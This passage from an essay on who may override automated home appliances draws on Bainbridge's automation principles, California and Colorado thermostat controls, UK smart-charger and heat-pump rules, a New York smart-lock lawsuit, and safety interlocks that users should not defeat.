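
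### Controls that need little skill

Training is slow and expensive, so it often makes sense to reduce what people have to remember. The students in Bochum had to start the plant from memory in week 3, but a real operator can have the steps printed on a card beside the valves, with a number painted on each valve. A card can't cover every fault, and Bainbridge thought written procedures alone were inadequate in unfamiliar situations. But a card should still help with a routine job that people have forgotten how to do.

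She also passes on a suggestion to wire the most important gauges directly to the control panel and leave only the details to software. An operator who loses the AI and its dashboard would still have the readings needed to run the pumps.

Operators also have to find out that something has failed. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump is wearing out, the controller may run it harder until it can do no more. Bainbridge argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and she was wary of machines that degrade gracefully. A machine can do both if it alerts people at each step. A thermostat that has lost its AI and gone back to its stored schedule can keep the house warm and display a plain message about the change.

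Some failures happen too fast for people to handle. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response wherever an operator would have only seconds to act, and thought that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Even a plant with excellent staff can therefore need automatic backups such as Simplex.

For a home, the best manual control is probably one the family uses anyway. People who turn a dial every day will notice at once if it breaks, and almost anybody can work it. If U is close to zero and *p* is 99%, the formula gives one unrecovered failure about every 46 years. The dial might depend on the maker's server, so once a year the owner should unplug the router, turn the dial up and check that the burner lights.

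## Who may override whom

A law that said only "keep manual control" would not settle who may use that control, and people can disagree about this even when the controls work perfectly. A grid operator short of power may want homes to use less air conditioning just when families want more. Landlords and tenants disagree about who may control front-door locks, and some safety devices block commands from everybody.

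### Thermostats that customers could not override

In early 2008, California's energy commission was planning a building code that would have required radio-controlled thermostats in new buildings. In an emergency, such as an imminent blackout, a utility could have sent a signal to change the temperature setting by any amount. The thermostat would "not allow customer changes to thermostat settings during emergency events", according to the draft quoted in Electricity Forum's *State proposes to take control of home temps*. Owners could not have removed the radio receiver either.

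The Utility Reform Network (2007), which represents households and small businesses that pay utility bills, had already focused on the thermostats in its comments on the draft that December. *Selling the Smart Grid* (2008), in Public Utilities Fortnightly, reports that the commission expected builders to object but faced a public outcry. Mark Toney of The Utility Reform Network called the plan a "Big Brother thermostat program".

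Arthur Rosenfeld, one of the commissioners, had a good argument for the proposal. When supply falls short, the usual last resort is to cut power to whole neighbourhoods in turn. If every home gave up a few degrees instead, he said, "there's a lot less pain to go around". The commission nevertheless withdrew the proposal, Grist reports.

California's later rules let households override grid signals. Under the California Energy Commission's *Joint Appendix JA5* (2022), a grid signal normally changes the thermostat's setting by 4°F (2.2°C), but occupants can choose another temperature at any time, even during the event. The display must show that an event is in progress, so people can tell why the house is getting warmer. No remote signal may set the thermostat above 90°F (32°C) or below 50°F (10°C) unless the occupants have changed those limits.

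The state has similar rules for other appliances that can shift their electricity use. The California Code of Regulations lets customers change an appliance's response to grid events whenever they like. Its *Appliance Specific Standards and Requirements* also requires pool controllers made since 29 September 2025 to let people start and stop the filter pump by hand on site. The controllers' factory settings keep the pump off between 4 and 9 p.m., when the grid is busiest.

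### Locked thermostats in Colorado

Xcel Energy, a utility with about 1.3 million customers in Colorado, used the kind of lock that California had abandoned. On 30 August 2022, during hot weather and a power plant outage, it locked about 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours.

These customers had joined voluntarily. Xcel gave them a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year, and they could normally override its settings, but not during an "energy emergency", according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). About 45,600 customers had enrolled, KNSI (2022) reported, so the lock affected nearly half of them. One customer said his thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Others said their homes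 had reached 88°F (31°C).

Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary. That is a fair answer to the charge of coercion, but this emergency was the first of its kind since the Colorado programme began. Customers had overridden Xcel's settings before, so they had little reason to expect the lock and discovered it only during the emergency.

Consent would mean more if the contract specified how hot the house could get and for how long, and exempted people whose health depends on cooling. The way a company asks also matters. California's rules on *Customer and Consumer Consent* require manufacturers of connected appliances to obtain consent in a way that makes the most of the appliance's flexibility. A manufacturer could read that as a reason to make agreeing easier than refusing.

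A utility can also ask people to use less electricity. Xcel issued an emergency alert in August 2025 because of high temperatures and another plant outage, according to a briefing by the Colorado General Assembly. An appeal leaves the decision with each household, but the utility can't know in advance how many will respond.

### How many overrides the grid can absorb

Suppose a grid operator is 60 MW short on a hot evening and has signed up 100,000 homes that can each cut demand by 1 kW. If nobody overrides the cut, demand falls by 100 MW.

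| Homes that override | Demand saved | Compared with the 60 MW needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 MW | 30 MW to spare |
| 30% | 70 MW | 10 MW to spare |
| 60% | 40 MW | 20 MW short |

The programme works as long as no more than 40% of households override. At 60%, the operator has to find another 20 MW, perhaps by cutting off 10,000 homes that use 2 kW each. This would illustrate Rosenfeld's argument, because 60,000 households would keep their normal cooling while 10,000 lost their cooling, lights and fridges.

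But the operator doesn't need to lock every thermostat. If 33,400 households accepted a lock for a larger payment, they would save 33.4 MW. Even if 60% of the other 66,600 overrode, the remaining 40% would save 26.6 MW, for a total of 60 MW. The operator could also save 60 MW at the same override rate by signing up 150,000 homes and locking none of them.

These invented figures leave out two difficulties. People are most likely to override on the hottest evenings, when reducing demand matters most, so an override rate measured in mild weather will lead the operator to expect too few overrides. The saving also shrinks with time, because once a house has warmed by 4°F, its air conditioner starts running again to hold the new temperature.

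### Chargers and heaters in Britain

Under the UK Government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, the owner of a home car charger in Britain can override both its preset charging hours and a company's remote adjustments. The preset hours normally avoid the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. The regulations separately require a charger to remain able to charge a car when it loses its network connection.

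Each charger must also wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts, unless the owner cancels the delay. If 10,000 cars began charging at 7 kW the moment a cheap rate started, demand would jump by 70 MW. If the starts are spread evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by 7 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. One driver can cancel the delay without causing harm, but an app that cancelled it for everybody could bring back the sudden jump in demand.

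The 2021 rules leave a gap between the two protections. The owner's controls don't have to be on the charger, so they may exist only in a phone app. If the app needs the maker's server and the connection fails at 5 p.m., the charger might follow its stored schedule and not start until 10. It can still charge a car, as the law requires, but a driver who needs to reach a hospital at 7 would have no way to start it sooner.

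*The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, a draft the UK Government published in December 2025, would replace these rules and extend them to home batteries and many electric heaters, including most heat pumps. A heater that lost its connection would have to keep heating rooms or water. If it failed to, it would have to notify the user, much as Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Users could override remote adjustments.

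The draft requires heaters to have a digital interface on a separate device, such as a phone, but does not require a button or dial on the heater. California's rules therefore guarantee manual control of pool pumps more strongly than the British draft would for heat pumps. Citizens Advice, a British consumer charity, asked the government to consider people who need predictable warmth or struggle with complex digital interfaces. These people may be unable to rely on an override that works only through a phone.

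The government still intends the heater and battery rules to apply from 31 December 2027, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026). If Parliament agrees, companies that adjust home appliances remotely will also need a licence from March 2028. The proposed licence conditions cover a customer's ability to leave a service and the size of exit fees.

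The department plans to exempt companies from licensing if they adjust appliances only for the customer's benefit and don't sell the flexibility to grid operators or electricity traders. An AI service that shifted a heat pump's running hours just to cut the household's bill might not need a licence. A wrong command from that service would leave the house as cold as a wrong command from the grid operator, so the override on the appliance matters even more when the service is unlicensed.

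### Tenants who wanted metal keys

In 2018 the owners of an apartment building in Manhattan installed electronic locks made by Latch on the lobby, mailroom and lift. Tenants could open them with a phone app. Five tenants sued because they wanted ordinary keys.

The owners told the court that the locks were for security. Older tenants suspected that the technology was a way to push them out, according to CBS News. One tenant, Charlotte Pfahl, complained that the landlord was notified whenever she came home, The Register (2019) reported. Under Latch's privacy policy, the app could collect location data and use it for marketing, according to Engadget's *Tenants win right to have physical keys in NY smart lock case* (2019).

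In May 2019 a judge approved a settlement in which the owners agreed to provide mechanical keys. The tenants' lawyer called it a huge victory for tenants throughout the city, according to Gothamist's *Hell's Kitchen Landlord Sued For Keyless Entry System Agrees To Provide Keys*. The settlement was useful publicity, but it bound only the people who signed it, so other tenants could not have relied on it in court.

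New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act, passed in 2021, requires landlords to get tenants' consent before collecting data through electronic entry systems, and generally to delete or anonymise access records within 90 days. This helps with the complaint about tracking but does much less for someone locked out because their phone is dead.

Landlords may prefer electronic locks because the owner can cancel an electronic credential in seconds, whereas a lost metal key may mean replacing the lock and giving everyone else a new key. A former tenant may also have kept a copy of a metal key, which puts the neighbours at risk. But a landlord can limit copying by using a patented key that ordinary shops can't cut, and can still offer the app to people who like it. The tenant has the stronger claim to a fallback, being the one harmed by a lockout at night, though the landlord has more right to decide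 who else may hold a key.

### Protections that nobody should bypass

Some controls should be impossible for the household, the landlord or the grid operator to override. On many gas hobs, a probe in the flame produces a small voltage when hot, which holds the gas valve open. If the flame goes out, the probe cools and a spring closes the valve. When somebody opens a microwave oven, switches in the door cut power to the part that produces the microwaves. American rules require at least two of these interlocks, and at least one must be impossible to operate with a finger.

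A manual control changes where a command comes from. Protections still check the result, whether the command came from a person, a timer or an AI. Bypassing a protection removes that check.

| Equipment | Operating it by hand | Defeating its protection |
|---|---|---|
| Gas boiler | Pressing a button for heat | Wiring around the flame sensor |
| Microwave oven | Setting the time with a dial | Jamming the door switches so that it runs open |
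| Powered gate | Cranking it open in a power cut | Disconnecting the sensor that stops it when it hits somebody |
| Car charger | Starting a charge now | Disabling the cut-out that detects leaking current |

The button on the relay box in the imagined house is safe to press because the boiler still shuts off the gas if there is no flame. The same wiring protects the family if an AI turns on the heat at the wrong moment.

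Even flame supervision includes a small manual bypass. To light a hob, the cook holds the knob down for a few seconds, which keeps the valve open until the probe is hot. The bypass is safe because it lasts only while someone is there holding the knob.

A safety cutoff can also shut down a healthy machine. If dirt on the flame sensor stops a boiler in January, the right fallback is a separate heater until a fitter arrives. A family that bypasses the sensor to get the heat back could fill the house with gas and endanger the neighbours too, because the burner would run without a flame check.

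The British draft would require a smart appliance to override a remote signal or a user's command that would put people or property at risk. The 2021 charger rules limited only what users could do, so the new wording is better suited to appliances that take commands from an AI.

Another clause goes too far because it would require a heater to ignore any user command that risked damaging the heater. When the pipes are about to freeze, a family might sensibly run a heat pump hard enough to shorten its life. Building codes already let firefighters override devices that protect only equipment, and a household could have a similar right when its safety is at stake.

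A maker may also describe a commercial restriction as a safety measure. The 2021 rules entitle the buyer of a charger to a copy of its technical file, which explains how the maker met each requirement. Under the draft, only the government could demand the file. Restoring the buyer's right would let owners check which hazard a lock is supposed to prevent.

### Splitting the difference

Households have a good claim to priority because they have information that a remote controller lacks, such as that a baby has a fever. Their override also protects them from false signals. Under California's 2008 plan, nobody could have corrected the temperature at home if an intruder had taken over the emergency channel. Grid operators can answer that one family's override may contribute to somebody else's blackout. A landlord can make a similar argument when a tenant turns the heating off and a burst pipe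 floods the flat below.

A utility could limit overrides in an emergency by charging, say, $10 for each one. In the example with 100,000 homes, the charge would only have to reduce the share of homes that override from 60% to 40%. But $10 is harder for poor households to pay, so people with a medical need should be able to override for free.

A time limit can also help. The British draft would let users cancel the random delay once, and the delay would return at the next use. A utility could likewise allow each home one hour of override during a four-hour event. If 60% of homes used their hour and spread it evenly, only 15% would be overriding at any moment, and the operator would still save 85 MW. If they all picked the hottest hour, the operator would save only 40 MW in that hour, so the utility would have to stagger the overrides.

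The third compromise is a guaranteed minimum. New York City lets landlords run the boiler, but from October to May they must keep flats at 68°F (20°C) or more during the day when it is below 55°F (13°C) outside, and at 62°F (17°C) or more at night. The landlord can let an AI choose the temperature above those minimums. California's remote limits of 50 and 90°F work similarly, but they are far too wide to keep people comfortable, since a utility could have set every locked thermostat in Colorado to 88°F and stayed within them.

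The thermostat should store the minimum temperature itself, so that a bad server update can't remove it. The thermostat can then keep rejecting dangerous settings, even when the command appears to come from the utility.
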